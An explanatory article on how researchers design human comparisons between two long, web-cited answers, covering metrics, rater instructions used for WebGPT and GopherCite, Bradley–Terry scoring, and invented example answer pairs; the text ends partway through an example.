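# Designing human comparisons of two long answers that cite web sources

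## Why ask people to choose between two cited answers?

In a pairwise preference comparison, a person, called the rater, sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. Researchers often use this method for long-form question answering, in which a computer system answers an open question with a paragraph or more of text. Since about 2021, many such systems have searched the web before answering and cited the pages their answers draw on, using links, numbered references, page titles or quotations. These citations give the rater more information for judging the answers, but the task's designer also has more to decide, such as how much of each cited page to show the rater and how much the citations should count.

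### An open question has no answer key

Many of the questions in this research come from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and other users vote on the replies. A typical question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. Here are two answers to it, invented for illustration.

> Answer A: Jellyfish have no brain, but they have nerves. A loose net of nerve cells runs through the body, so a touch at one point sets off a signal that spreads and makes the muscles contract. Small sense organs around the rim of the bell detect tilt and light. Source: "Jellyfish", an online encyclopedia.

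> Answer B: They get by because their lives are simple! A jellyfish drifts, stings what it bumps into and digests it, so a brain would have very little to do. The stinging cells fire on contact, a bit like a mousetrap. Sources: "How jellyfish sting", an aquarium's website; "Ten strange sea animals", a travel magazine; "Ask a diver", a blog.

Answer A corrects the question's mistaken assumption that jellyfish have no nerves. Answer B does not, but it is easier to read, explains more directly how jellyfish survive, and cites more pages. There is no answer key to determine which is better, and a third answer with almost no words in common with either might be better than both.

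For years researchers scored long answers by word overlap. The usual metric was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in the same order but with gaps allowed, with a reference answer written by a person. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested ROUGE-L on ELI5, where each question has about 12 human answers to serve as references. Some of the texts they scored did not answer the question.

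| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| A human answer to some other question, picked at random | 16.2 |
| RAG, a 2020 system that retrieves documents before it writes | 16.1 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |

In automatic scoring, simply copying the question scored higher than a real system and came close to a human answer. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored higher than the human answer, but when they showed people both, 68% of the votes went to the human answer, 14% went to the system's, and the rest were ties.

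In another experiment, they replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random paragraphs from Wikipedia, and ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Human raters showed only a small preference, with 40% choosing the answers written from the retrieved documents and 33% choosing those written from random paragraphs. A high score or a large share of human votes is therefore no evidence that a system used its sources.

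*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 automatic metrics, including newer ones, and found none that reliably matched people's overall preferences between long answers.

The remaining option is to ask people, but they find long answers hard to compare. Krishna and colleagues interviewed their raters, who were mostly computer science graduate students and took about two minutes per pair. The raters often did not know enough about the topic to say whether an answer was correct, and they had the most trouble with answers that were right in one part and muddled in another.

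Citations were partly meant to make raters' work easier. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser, collected passages and wrote an answer with references to them. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, required the references so that raters could judge factual accuracy without doing their own research. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) sent the question to Google Search and replied with a claim and a word-for-word quotation from a page it had found. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, preferred quotations to bare links because a rater can check a passage faster than a whole page. Both teams showed raters two answers at a time and wrote criteria for choosing between them.

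### Why a choice and not a score

When people mark answers one at a time, for example from 1 to 7, they use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgements both by choosing and by giving marks out of 5. The share of extreme marks (a 1 or a 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. If different people mark different answers, the average marks depend on who did the marking as well as on the quality of the answers. Asking each person to choose between two answers removes most of this problem, because the same person's habits apply to both. The experts also agreed more when choosing. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with choices, and from 0.71 to 0.87 with marks.

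Choosing also tends to be quicker than scoring. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave crowd workers seven tasks, such as guessing people's ages from photographs and counting misspelled words. Each task had two versions, one asking for a number and the other asking which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and compared the errors. Choosing was faster in all seven tasks (31 seconds against 70 for the ages) and less error-prone in six, according to the revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). The exception was judging advertising taglines, where workers who chose disagreed with one another 44% of the time, compared with 42% for workers who scored. This exception matters here because the taglines were the only task that asked for an opinion of a piece of writing,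 and none of the tasks involved long answers.

A single choice also carries less information than a score between 0 and 100, but it may be less noisy. Under the statistical models Shah and colleagues used, the error in the final estimates shrinks at the same rate with more judgements for both methods, so choices give more accurate estimates when each choice is sufficiently less noisy than each score. They advise trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known. This is hard to do for long answers, because there is no agreed true value for their overall quality.

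*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports the most relevant direct test. People rated short, uncited answers from a small language model on a scale of 1 to 7, and separately, people chose between the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave the same result on only about 41% of 500 pairs. This overstates the disagreement, because in most of the mismatches one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, which is still a poor match, since random choices would differ half the time. These disagreements were mostly on pairs that people saw as close in quality, but those are also the pairs a designer most needs help with.

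A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either one is good, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this. If both jellyfish answers were entirely wrong, the rater would still pick one, and the tally would show a win. Allowing ties does not solve the problem, since a tie between two excellent answers looks the same as a tie between two useless ones. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that generate video with sound, uses choices for speech quality but absolute marks for the legibility of on-screen text, because two videos full of gibberish text might tie.

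GopherCite's raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each answer before choosing between them: was it a plausible reply, and did the quotation support it? Menick and colleagues could then report that 67% of the system's answers to a set of ELI5 questions passed both tests, a figure they could not have calculated from a count of wins.

Xu and colleagues have a different objection to the overall choice. They hired experts to compare answers and explain their votes, and found that experts often disagreed because they gave different weight to qualities such as completeness and ease of reading. A single vote doesn't show how each expert weighed these qualities. They recommend collecting judgements on each quality separately. This is sensible for diagnosis, but somebody still has to weigh the qualities against each other before deciding which system to use.

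### What the votes are for

The simplest way to use votes is to count them. Nakano and colleagues reported that raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answer on Reddit.

Votes also feed public rankings. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Its Search Arena does the same for models that search the web, and its ranking for 25 February used 247,944 votes across 22 models (Arena, 2026). The company Scale AI runs a similar ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released the first 12,000 or so search votes, and they caution that the preferred answer is the one that suited the user, not necessarily the correct one.

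Training is probably the use with the largest consequences. A reward model learns from votes to predict which answer people will prefer. OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons for WebGPT and trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of them. The best version of WebGPT then wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted score. DeepMind used GopherCite's reward model in the same way, and also to train the system further and to decide when it should decline to answer. If raters reward something the designer never intended, such as a long list of sources, selecting answers with a reward model will favour it too.

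Whether judges choose between answers or mark each one can change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues used feedback from an AI model to train two reward models, one on marks and one on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When human judges compared the results by choosing, the system built on choices improved on the original by 11.2 percentage points and the system built on marks by 5.3. When human judges gave marks, the order reversed slightly, with the system built on choices improving by 4.3 points and the system built on marks by 5. A team that both trains and tests with choices should expect a somewhat flattering result.

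### From votes to scores

Counting wins works for two systems. With 22 it becomes misleading, because a system that mostly met weak opponents will have a high win rate. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a score, written s, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

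If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and each side wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the votes, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, and neither does Arena's rescaling of its published scores to resemble chess ratings.

Logistic regression fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The model assumes that all the systems can be placed on a single scale. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, A must beat C about 88% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for detail, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

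WebGPT's reward model used the same formula, but with a score for each individual answer, computed by a neural network from the text. The usual training penalty for each vote is −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer). The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty.

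Researchers can also use the model to estimate how strongly some measurable feature goes along with winning. They add a term for the difference between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g × d)))

Here d is the measured difference, for instance in the number of citations, and g is a coefficient that the computer estimates together with the scores. If two systems are equally strong and g is 0.2, a one-unit difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55% for the system with the higher value, and a two-unit difference raises it to about 60%. The effect is smaller when one system is already favored, so a one-unit difference raises a 73% chance of winning to 77%.

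A "unit" often does not mean one citation. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, divides the difference between two answers by their sum, because a gap of 20 words is much larger between 20 and 40 than between 500 and 520. Ten citations against five therefore count as 5/15, or about 0.33, and the difference reaches a full unit only when one answer has citations and the other has none. Miroyan and colleagues also use normalised differences, so their coefficient of 0.209 for citation count does not mean five percentage points for every extra link.

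The same extra terms can help remove bias from a ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added a term in May 2026 to cancel an advantage for the model on the left of the screen, which had appeared in one new source of votes. Style is harder to correct for. In August 2025, Arena returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search ranking because style seemed to affect votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

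None of this shows that a feature causes votes. A system that cites more pages may also have read more pages and written a better answer, and the citation term will then include the effect of the extra reading. Li and colleagues give the same warning about length, and say that randomised trials are the way to test for causation.

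## What are raters told to do?

OpenAI and DeepMind each published two sets of instructions for their raters. Under all four, raters ended by choosing between two answers, but the sets differed in what raters could see of the sources and how freely they could look things up. They also differed on which faults should make an answer lose, so an answer that won under one set could lose under another.

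### Free text with links

Menick and colleagues wrote one set for comparing GopherCite's answers with answers from Reddit. The rater saw a question and two answers, each in a single text box with its sources linked in the text. (The researchers had merged GopherCite's claim and quotation into one text so that it looked more like a Reddit post.) The rater then had to:

1. Read both answers without opening the linked pages and without using Google or any other outside tool. The rater could guess from a page's address or title how reliable it was, and could take that into account.
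2. Tick a box for each answer that was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply if the question had come up in conversation. An off-topic or incoherent answer got no tick.
3. Choose the ticked answer if only one answer had a tick.
4. Otherwise choose freely. Helpful answers were better, as were "natural" ones, meaning more fluent and coherent. Convincing answers were better too. So were detailed ones, but "only up to a point": they needed enough detail to convince, without becoming a burden to read.
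5. Try to find a reason to prefer one answer, and press "Unsure" only if there was none.
6. Justify the choice in at least seven words, and explain any missing tick.

Plausibility is a gate criterion here, a yes-or-no test that settles the choice when only one answer passes. The qualities in step 4 are secondary criteria, which the rater can weigh in any way. Menick and colleagues did not say, for example, how to weigh fluency against detail, or whether a reliable-looking source should outweigh either.

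Two competent answers will usually both be plausible, so the gate probably settled few of these pairs. Most votes would then have depended on the secondary criteria. Menick and colleagues found that raters in this task often preferred an answer for its structure rather than its content. One rater commented that it was sometimes hard to choose when both answers gave much the same information in different words.

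The researchers didn't directly ask raters at any step whether an answer was true. The closest they came was "convincing", which they explained with the question "Does the answer convince you that the answer is correct?" A rater who can't look anything up may not be able to judge much more than that.

The written reason was partly meant to make raters think, and it also gave the researchers something to read when a vote looked odd. Raters had to name the parts of the question and answers that mattered, but the minimum was only seven words, so "The selected answer explains the cause more clearly" would pass even though it fits almost any pair. The reason a rater writes after choosing may also differ from the real reason for the choice. Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on the votes and the ticks, not on these comments.

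In their comments, raters had to call the answers "selected" and "unselected" rather than "left" and "right", because the software put the two answers in random order. Some raters prefer one side of the screen regardless of what is on it. Over many votes, random order stops this bias from favouring one system, though it doesn't correct any single vote.

### A claim beside a quotation

Menick and colleagues gave their other set of instructions to raters comparing two of GopherCite's own answers, and they trained the reward model on votes of this kind. Raters saw a chat-like screen, with each answer next to a web page's title and a word-for-word quotation from the page. The researchers left out the page's URL so that raters would judge the quotation on its own, and again told them not to use Google or other tools.

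These instructions opened with a warning that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" machine learning model and might be anything from perfectly correct to "deliberately lying to you". The free-text instructions had no such warning, which makes sense because a person wrote one answer in each of those pairs.

GopherCite's raters had to accept that each quotation was genuine and came from Wikipedia, and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. But GopherCite could also quote ordinary websites, which are much less safe to assume correct.

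The instructions included a model example with a question about the tilt of the Earth's axis, the answer "23.4°" and a quoted Wikipedia sentence giving that figure. A separate tab had more examples with the researchers' own ratings.

Raters could tick two boxes for each answer, "Plausible" and "Supported". "Plausible" meant the same as before. "Supported" meant that the evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters had to leave this box empty if they knew the answer was false, or if they needed any further information, including their own knowledge, to be convinced.

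If one answer had both ticks and the other did not, the rater had to prefer the one with both. In all other cases the rater could choose freely, even when one answer had one tick and the other had none. Each answer can have four combinations of ticks, so a pair can have 16, and the rule settles only six of them.

The secondary criteria were shorter than in the free-text version. Raters were told to prefer answers that were helpful, used more natural, fluent English, or required less reading, for instance because the evidence was shorter. The preference for less reading is almost the reverse of the free-text version's preference for detail, but it suits the format. A system can get more answers marked as supported by quoting as much as possible, and this preference discourages that.

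A rater who could not choose had three options:

- a tie because both answers were good and nearly identical
- a tie because both were bad and nearly identical
- "genuinely unsure", for instance because the question made no sense

Separate buttons let raters distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two useless ones. Much of that distinction was lost in training, where either kind of tie became a target of 50% for each side. The ticks made up for some of the loss, because Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on two equally weighted tasks, predicting which answer the rater preferred and predicting whether each answer had both ticks. The model therefore learned something about whether an answer was acceptable, as well as whether raters preferred it.

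### Seven steps and a ranked list

WebGPT's raters had far more to do. Nakano and colleagues gave their contractors a video and a detailed instruction document, on the grounds that a comparison should be as unambiguous as possible. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it made no sense or should not be answered. A flagged question ended the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references, which were passages WebGPT had copied from web pages.
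3. Rate how trustworthy each reference was, if the answer relied on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it was supported and how relevant it was to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on several scales: the amount of unsupported information, the amount of irrelevant information, the usefulness of the information at different levels of support, and coherence.
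7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

Each comparison in steps 6 and 7 had five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". Contractors did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

For the final rating, Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to use their best judgment but to consider these points roughly in order of priority:

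1. whether the answer contained unsupported information
2. whether it answered the core question
3. whether it gave additional helpful information, even if this did not answer the question directly
4. how coherent it was, and whether it had citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contained, which could move up the list in extreme cases

Ranked priorities and gates can give different results. GopherCite's raters judged each answer as either supported or not, so an answer with one unsupported sentence and an answer with ten both failed, and a rater was free to prefer the one with ten. WebGPT's raters compared the amount of unsupported information, so they had a clear reason to prefer the answer with less. Taken literally, however, WebGPT's list would rank a well-sourced answer that missed the question above a good answer with one unsupported claim. GopherCite's raters would probably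 have rejected the off-topic answer as implausible.

Gates are also easier to enforce. A researcher can search the data for votes that contradict the rater's own ticks, then ask the rater about them or discard them. This is harder when raters apply a list "roughly", because hardly any single vote is clearly a mistake.

A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes on average, compared with about two for the graduate students in Krishna and colleagues' study. At that rate, the roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only 10% of tasks and could skip everything except the final rating in the rest. OpenAI paid contractors by the hour rather than by the task, so they had no financial reason to hurry.

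Towards the end, Nakano and colleagues dropped the flags for bad questions, which they thought contractors were overusing, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence every time.

The researchers used only the final rating in training, and they merged "much better" with "better". They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings, much as DeepMind did with its ticks, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy at predicting the final choice. The earlier steps may still be useful, since a contractor who has just checked every claim may give a better final rating. But the WebGPT results don't show whether five careful comparisons are worth more than 25 quick ones, which matters to a designer with a limited budget.

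### Three questions and a search engine

Nakano and colleagues wrote a much shorter set of instructions for comparing WebGPT with the top-voted answers on Reddit. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want. So they hired new contractors who had never seen the long document, removed the citations and references from WebGPT's answers, and asked for three comparisons:

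- Accuracy: which answer is more factually accurate?
- Coherence: which answer is easier to follow?
- Overall usefulness: which answer would be more helpful to the person who asked?

The contractors had to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them, because answers might contain "subtly incorrect or fabricated information". These were the only instructions that required raters to look things up, but they also prohibited clicking links in the question or answer. Raters had to judge the remaining text.

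Most of the instructions dealt with awkward cases. Contractors had to read a bare title such as "Magnets" as a request to explain magnets. If a question was ambiguous, they had to pick the most likely meaning. An answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to a question about the current US president. When only one answer appeared, the contractor rated it on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", where "very bad" meant worse than having no answer at all.

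This version produced the 69% win rate against Reddit. Nakano and colleagues trusted that result less than the 56% win rate against human-written answers, which came from the full procedure. This was partly because short instructions make it harder to know why a rater chose one answer over another, and because facts are hard to check without references, even with a search engine.

These are fair points, but detailed criteria are still a concern. A contractor who has studied a long set of criteria may become very good at applying OpenAI's idea of a good answer, and the win rate will then partly measure how well the system fits those criteria. Nakano and colleagues even considered it an advantage that the people who wrote the rival answers had worked from very similar criteria.

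### The same two answers under all four sets

| | GopherCite, free text | GopherCite, quotation | WebGPT, full | WebGPT, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources on screen | Links in the text | Page title and quotation | Quoted passages with page title and site | WebGPT's removed |
| Looking things up | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not required | Required for claims that aren't obvious |
| Judged for each answer | Plausible | Plausible, supported | Trust in sources; support and relevance of claims | Nothing |
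| Rule for choosing | One gate, then free choice | Two gates, then free choice | Five ranked priorities, applied roughly | Rater's own view of what would help |
| If neither is better | Unsure | Good tie, bad tie, unsure | Equally good | Tie |
| Written reason | At least seven words | At least seven words | None | None |

An invented pair of answers shows how much these differences can matter. Both address why bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter.

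> Starch answer: Bread goes stale mainly because its starch hardens, not because it dries out. Baking softens the starch, which then slowly forms crystals. This happens fastest at fridge temperature. Toasting a stale slice softens it again. Source: "Why bread goes stale", a university food science department. Quotation: "After baking, softened starch gradually forms crystals again and the crumb becomes firm. The process is fastest at refrigerator temperatures and does not depend on drying."

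> Dry-air answer: Fridge air is very dry, so it pulls moisture out of the bread. Your kitchen is more humid, which keeps the loaf soft for longer. Source: "Ten fridge mistakes", a personal cooking blog. Quotation: "Dry fridge air sucks the moisture out of bread, while a humid kitchen keeps it soft."

The starch answer is right. The dry-air answer is a common mistake, since bread goes stale in the fridge even in a sealed bag.

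Suppose a rater follows GopherCite's free-text instructions and sees only the text, the page titles and the links. Both answers are plausible, so both pass the plausibility check. The starch answer has more detail and a source that looks more reliable, while the dry-air answer is easier to read. The rater would probably choose the starch answer, but the instructions allow either choice.

Under GopherCite's other set of instructions, with the quotations shown, the starch answer loses the tick for support because its quotation does not mention toasting and so does not cover the whole answer. The dry-air answer's quotation covers everything in it, and raters had to assume that the quoted source was correct, so this answer gets both ticks and must win. However, a rater who already knows that the dry-air answer is wrong must withhold its second tick and can again choose either answer.

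The starch answer loses the comparison because of its last sentence, even though that sentence is true and useful. Without it, both answers would pass both gates, and the rater could choose the starch answer for being more helpful. Training on votes like these rewards a system for leaving out anything its quotation does not cover. That is sensible if the aim is answers that people can check, but it makes the answer less useful when the missing sentence was the practical advice.

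The starch answer wins again under WebGPT's full procedure, which makes unsupported information the first priority. The rater would probably give the blog a low trust rating, leaving the dry-air answer without reliable support for its main claim. The university page supports the claims about starch, and the rater can accept the sentence about toasting as common knowledge.

Under the minimal instructions, the rater gets no sources. A quick search should turn up the explanation about starch, so the starch answer wins on accuracy. The dry-air answer may well win on coherence, and the rater then has to decide which matters more to the person who asked. The result also depends on whether the rater searches. Contractors only had to check claims that weren't obvious, and many people think it's obvious that dry air makes bread stale. The starch answer opens by contradicting that idea, which should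 prompt a search. If the other answer had been vaguer, the rater might not have checked the dry-air claim.

### What voters are told now

Large public comparisons now give voters much shorter instructions. On Search Arena, both answers come with citations that voters can click and a list of references they can expand. When Miroyan and colleagues collected their data in 2025, voters could continue the conversation and vote at any point with one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site placed the two models on the left and right at random. In *How It Works*, Arena tells voters to "decide which answer best fits your needs", without defining a good answer or asking them to check anything.

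Contractors need instructions on what a good answer looks like because they have no personal use for, say, an explanation of stale bread. People who ask their own questions already have something they want to know, and as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only they know the intent behind their prompt. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice when a response is wrong. They can open the sources, but the task doesn't require it.

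*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for scientific questions. A researcher asks about the literature in their field, two models answer from the same retrieved papers, and the researcher votes for the answer they prefer. A written reason is optional. The first 102 participants were atypical because each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training before voting. Researchers who later joined through the public site do not have to take the training.

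SciArena (Zhao et al.) also dealt with some problems by changing the answers. Bold text and bullet points can attract votes, so SciArena told the models to write plain text, then used another model to remove any remaining formatting and standardize the citations. This is probably more reliable than asking voters to ignore formatting, but it means that people vote on an edited version of what each model wrote.

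In SciArena, answer A received 9,107 of 20,832 votes and answer B received 9,392, with 1,746 ties and 587 votes for "both bad". Since the site picks both models at random, the near-even split suggests that screen position had little overall effect. Fewer than 3% of votes were for "both bad", but some voters who thought both answers were bad may have left without voting.

LLM judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people, sometimes get more guidance than these voters do. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four models judge pairs of answers from SciArena and one other dataset. They told each model to act as an expert and assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. Unlike the human voters, the models could not see the cited sources.

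Hou and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the prompt affected the models' decisions. Adding a sentence to counter the models' bias towards long answers changed at most about 3% of decisions, while asking the models to reason step by step before choosing changed up to about 16%.

People may respond differently. A direct test would give the same pairs to two groups of raters with different instructions. WebGPT's two sets can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because Nakano and colleagues also changed the opponent and the raters.

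## What do the criteria mean, and what happens when they conflict?

GopherCite's free-text instructions described a good answer as plausible, helpful, natural, convincing and detailed. Raters can interpret each of these everyday words in more than one way, and each is easy to confuse with a quality the designer may care about more, such as truth.

### Plausible

An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply to the question in conversation, whether or not it is true. In one example from Menick and colleagues, someone asked for the day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", which is about a Welsh club's rugby victory over New Zealand. GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977", which was marked plausible, presumably because the question asked for a date and the answer gave one. But the match took place in October 1972, and 17 March 1977 was a Thursday.

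An answer can also be supported but implausible. When GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page of strawberry trivia that contains the same sentence. The answer was marked "supported" but not "plausible". The quotation backs up everything in the answer, but the answer only restates the question, so in a conversation you would have to ask again.

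Another answer with the same pair of ratings is harder to judge. Someone asked whether Tor websites, which people reach through anonymity software, get free domains. GopherCite replied, "No, Tor websites use pseudo-domain names ending in .onion." The quotation confirmed this and explained that the names come from cryptographic keys, not a central registry. The "No" is probably the problem, because the person seems to have been asking about cost, and an address that nobody has to register is, if anything, free. But the answer corrects the idea that Tor sites have ordinary domains, so another rater could reasonably have ticked the box.

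GopherCite's answer about Swiss watches got both ticks. It claimed that people seek them out because they come at every price, from entry-level to luxury. A wide price range hardly explains why anyone wants a Swiss watch, and the quoted passage doesn't give it as a reason. The answer is not much better than the one about strawberries, but it does add something new after "because", which may be enough to make it seem like a reasonable reply.

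### Helpful

The whole instruction was "Helpful answers are better." "Helpful" most naturally means giving the person who asked what they need, which takes more than staying on topic.

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) collected paragraph-long answers to ambiguous factual questions and tested how well computer systems could write them. One question was when "under God" became part of the US Pledge of Allegiance. A system replied with a short history of the pledge, ending with the latest change to its wording on 14 June 1954. That is the right date for the law that added the phrase, but the reply never mentions "under God", so a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell that this was the change in question. A lenient rater might call the reply plausible, but it would be hard to call it helpful.

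Sometimes a helpful answer has to include something the person did not ask for. "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two correct answers, because a revolution replaced one king with another that year. Stelmakh and colleagues argue that a bare list of the two names may not satisfy someone who doesn't know about the revolution. A student checking a quiz answer might want only the names. A paid rater has to guess which of these people asked, and the instructions gave no guidance.

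### Fluent and coherent

"Natural" meant "more fluent and coherent", which combines two qualities in one criterion. Text is fluent if it reads like normal English from sentence to sentence, and coherent if it also fits together as a whole.

One ASQA question was "Who was the mother of dragons married to?", which is about Daenerys Targaryen from the novels *A Song of Ice and Fire*. A system identified the mother of dragons as Liz Pennykettle, a character from a different series of books, and said that she makes dragons out of clay and sells them at pottery fairs. It then repeated this description almost word for word. A rater thinking about fluency might give the reply decent marks because most of it is good English, but it doesn't make sense as a passage.

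Coherence is also part of the plausibility test, so GopherCite's raters had to judge it twice, first as a minimum standard and then as a matter of degree. If an answer rambled, the rater had to decide whether it was bad enough to lose outright or only slightly less natural than the other. Menick and colleagues left coherence out of the secondary criteria in the instructions for answers with quotations and mentioned only fluent English.

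Nakano and colleagues used "coherence" slightly differently. In their minimal instructions it meant "which answer is easier to follow", which depends on the reader as well as the text. An answer written for chemists can be fluent and well organised but impossible for a beginner to follow. Ease of understanding may matter more than fluency or coherence. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 written explanations from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's contractors, and in both groups it decided the choice more often than anything else. GopherCite's raters could count it under "natural" or "helpful", but were not told to.

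### Convincing

Whether an answer is convincing depends on the rater, so two raters can disagree about the same answer without either being wrong.

Xu and colleagues showed experts an answer that wrongly claimed blood thinners break up clots, and one expert marked it down for the error. A rater with no medical knowledge would have had little reason to doubt the claim, so they could have voted for the answer as the more convincing one while following GopherCite's instructions exactly. Conversely, someone who is sure that bread goes stale in the fridge because the air is dry may be unconvinced by the correct explanation, which involves starch.

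For a rater who already knows the answer, asking which response is more convincing is almost the same as asking which is correct. The less a rater knows, the more the question measures how persuasive the writing is. A designer who wants to know which response is correct should ask that directly and give raters a way to check.

### Detailed, up to a point

How much detail is enough to convince and how much is a burden to read both depend on the rater. Someone who already believes the answer needs hardly any detail to be convinced, while a sceptic may want a lot. The wording of this criterion also overlaps with the previous one, so an answer can earn credit twice for the same persuasive detail.

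Detail is easy to confuse with length. "Water boils at about 95°C in Denver" is more detailed than a paragraph saying that altitude affects cooking in many ways. WebGPT's contractors seem to have understood the difference, since Xu and colleagues found that they often chose an answer for being short and to the point, and also for giving specifics instead of generalities.

Detail is harder to judge when it is correct and relevant but useful only to some readers. An answer about why the sky is blue might mention that scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. This could convince a physics student but make most other people stop reading.

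### Why only plausibility is a gate

A criterion can serve as a gate only if raters can judge each answer pass or fail on its own, and if failing is so bad that no other quality could make up for it. Plausibility meets both conditions fairly well. If an answer is about the wrong subject, it doesn't matter how well it reads. Raters also need less outside knowledge to judge plausibility than to judge truth, although they sometimes need a little, as in the Tor example.

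The other four criteria are worded as comparisons. Helpful answers, for example, "are better". Most competent answers are helpful to some degree, so a yes/no mark would hide the difference between a slightly helpful answer and a very helpful one. A pass/fail test for fluency would make a useful answer in poor English lose to one in good English with no useful content. A pass/fail test for detail would need two limits, one for too little and one for too much, and raters would set them in different places.

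"Convincing" is a borderline case, since Menick and colleagues explained it with a yes-or-no question. Their quotation instructions used a similar criterion, "supported", as a gate, but there the rater had a quotation to judge from. If raters see free text and don't look anything up, a gate for "convincing" would mostly lead them to reject answers they found surprising.

Requiring raters to apply a criterion first doesn't guarantee that a system trained on their votes will meet it. With one version of GopherCite, people found a smaller share of ELI5 answers plausible as the reward model chose from more candidates. The reward model was not trained to predict plausibility separately, so it may have favoured answers with convincing quotations that did not quite fit the question.

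### Two careful raters can disagree

Menick and colleagues didn't rank or weight the other four qualities, and introduced them only as "additional criteria you can use". On a strict reading, raters don't have to use them at all.

Suppose someone asks why their kettle has a white crust and how to remove it. These two invented answers cite the same page from a water company.

> Clumsy answer: The white is calcium carbonate, it comes from hard water when is heated. Acid dissolves it. Put half vinegar half water, boil, leave one hour, pour away. Then boil only water two times or the tea has vinegar taste.

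> Smooth answer: That chalky crust is limescale, a familiar sight in any home with hard water. It forms as the water heats up, and over time it can make a kettle slower and noisier. Happily, it's harmless, and a mild household acid will soon shift it.

Both are plausible. Two raters, Ines and Paul, agree completely on how good each answer is in each respect:

| Marks out of 5 | Clumsy answer | Smooth answer |
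|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 2 |
| Fluent and coherent | 2 | 5 |
| Convincing | 3 | 4 |
| Suitably detailed | 4 | 3 |

With equal weights, the answers tie at 14 marks each. Ines thinks helpfulness matters most, so she gives it 40% of the weight and the other three criteria 20% each. The clumsy answer then wins by 3.8 to 3.2. Paul gives 50% to fluency, 20% each to helpfulness and persuasiveness, and 10% to detail, so for him the smooth answer wins by 4.0 to 3.0. Real raters don't do this arithmetic, but they still have to make the same trade-off. Training Ines and Paul on what the criteria mean would not make them vote the same way, because they already agree on that.

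A ranked list of criteria would help here. Nakano and colleagues ranked answering the core question above coherence, and the two answers are about equally well supported, so WebGPT's raters should have chosen the clumsy answer.

Weights would not resolve every conflict. Now suppose the question is why people yawn.

> Confident answer: We yawn to take in more oxygen. When you are tired you breathe slowly, carbon dioxide builds up in your blood, and a yawn clears it with one deep breath.

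> Cautious answer: Nobody knows for certain. People used to think that yawning brought in extra oxygen, but volunteers who breathed pure oxygen in an experiment yawned just as often. It may cool the brain or keep us alert, but researchers still disagree.

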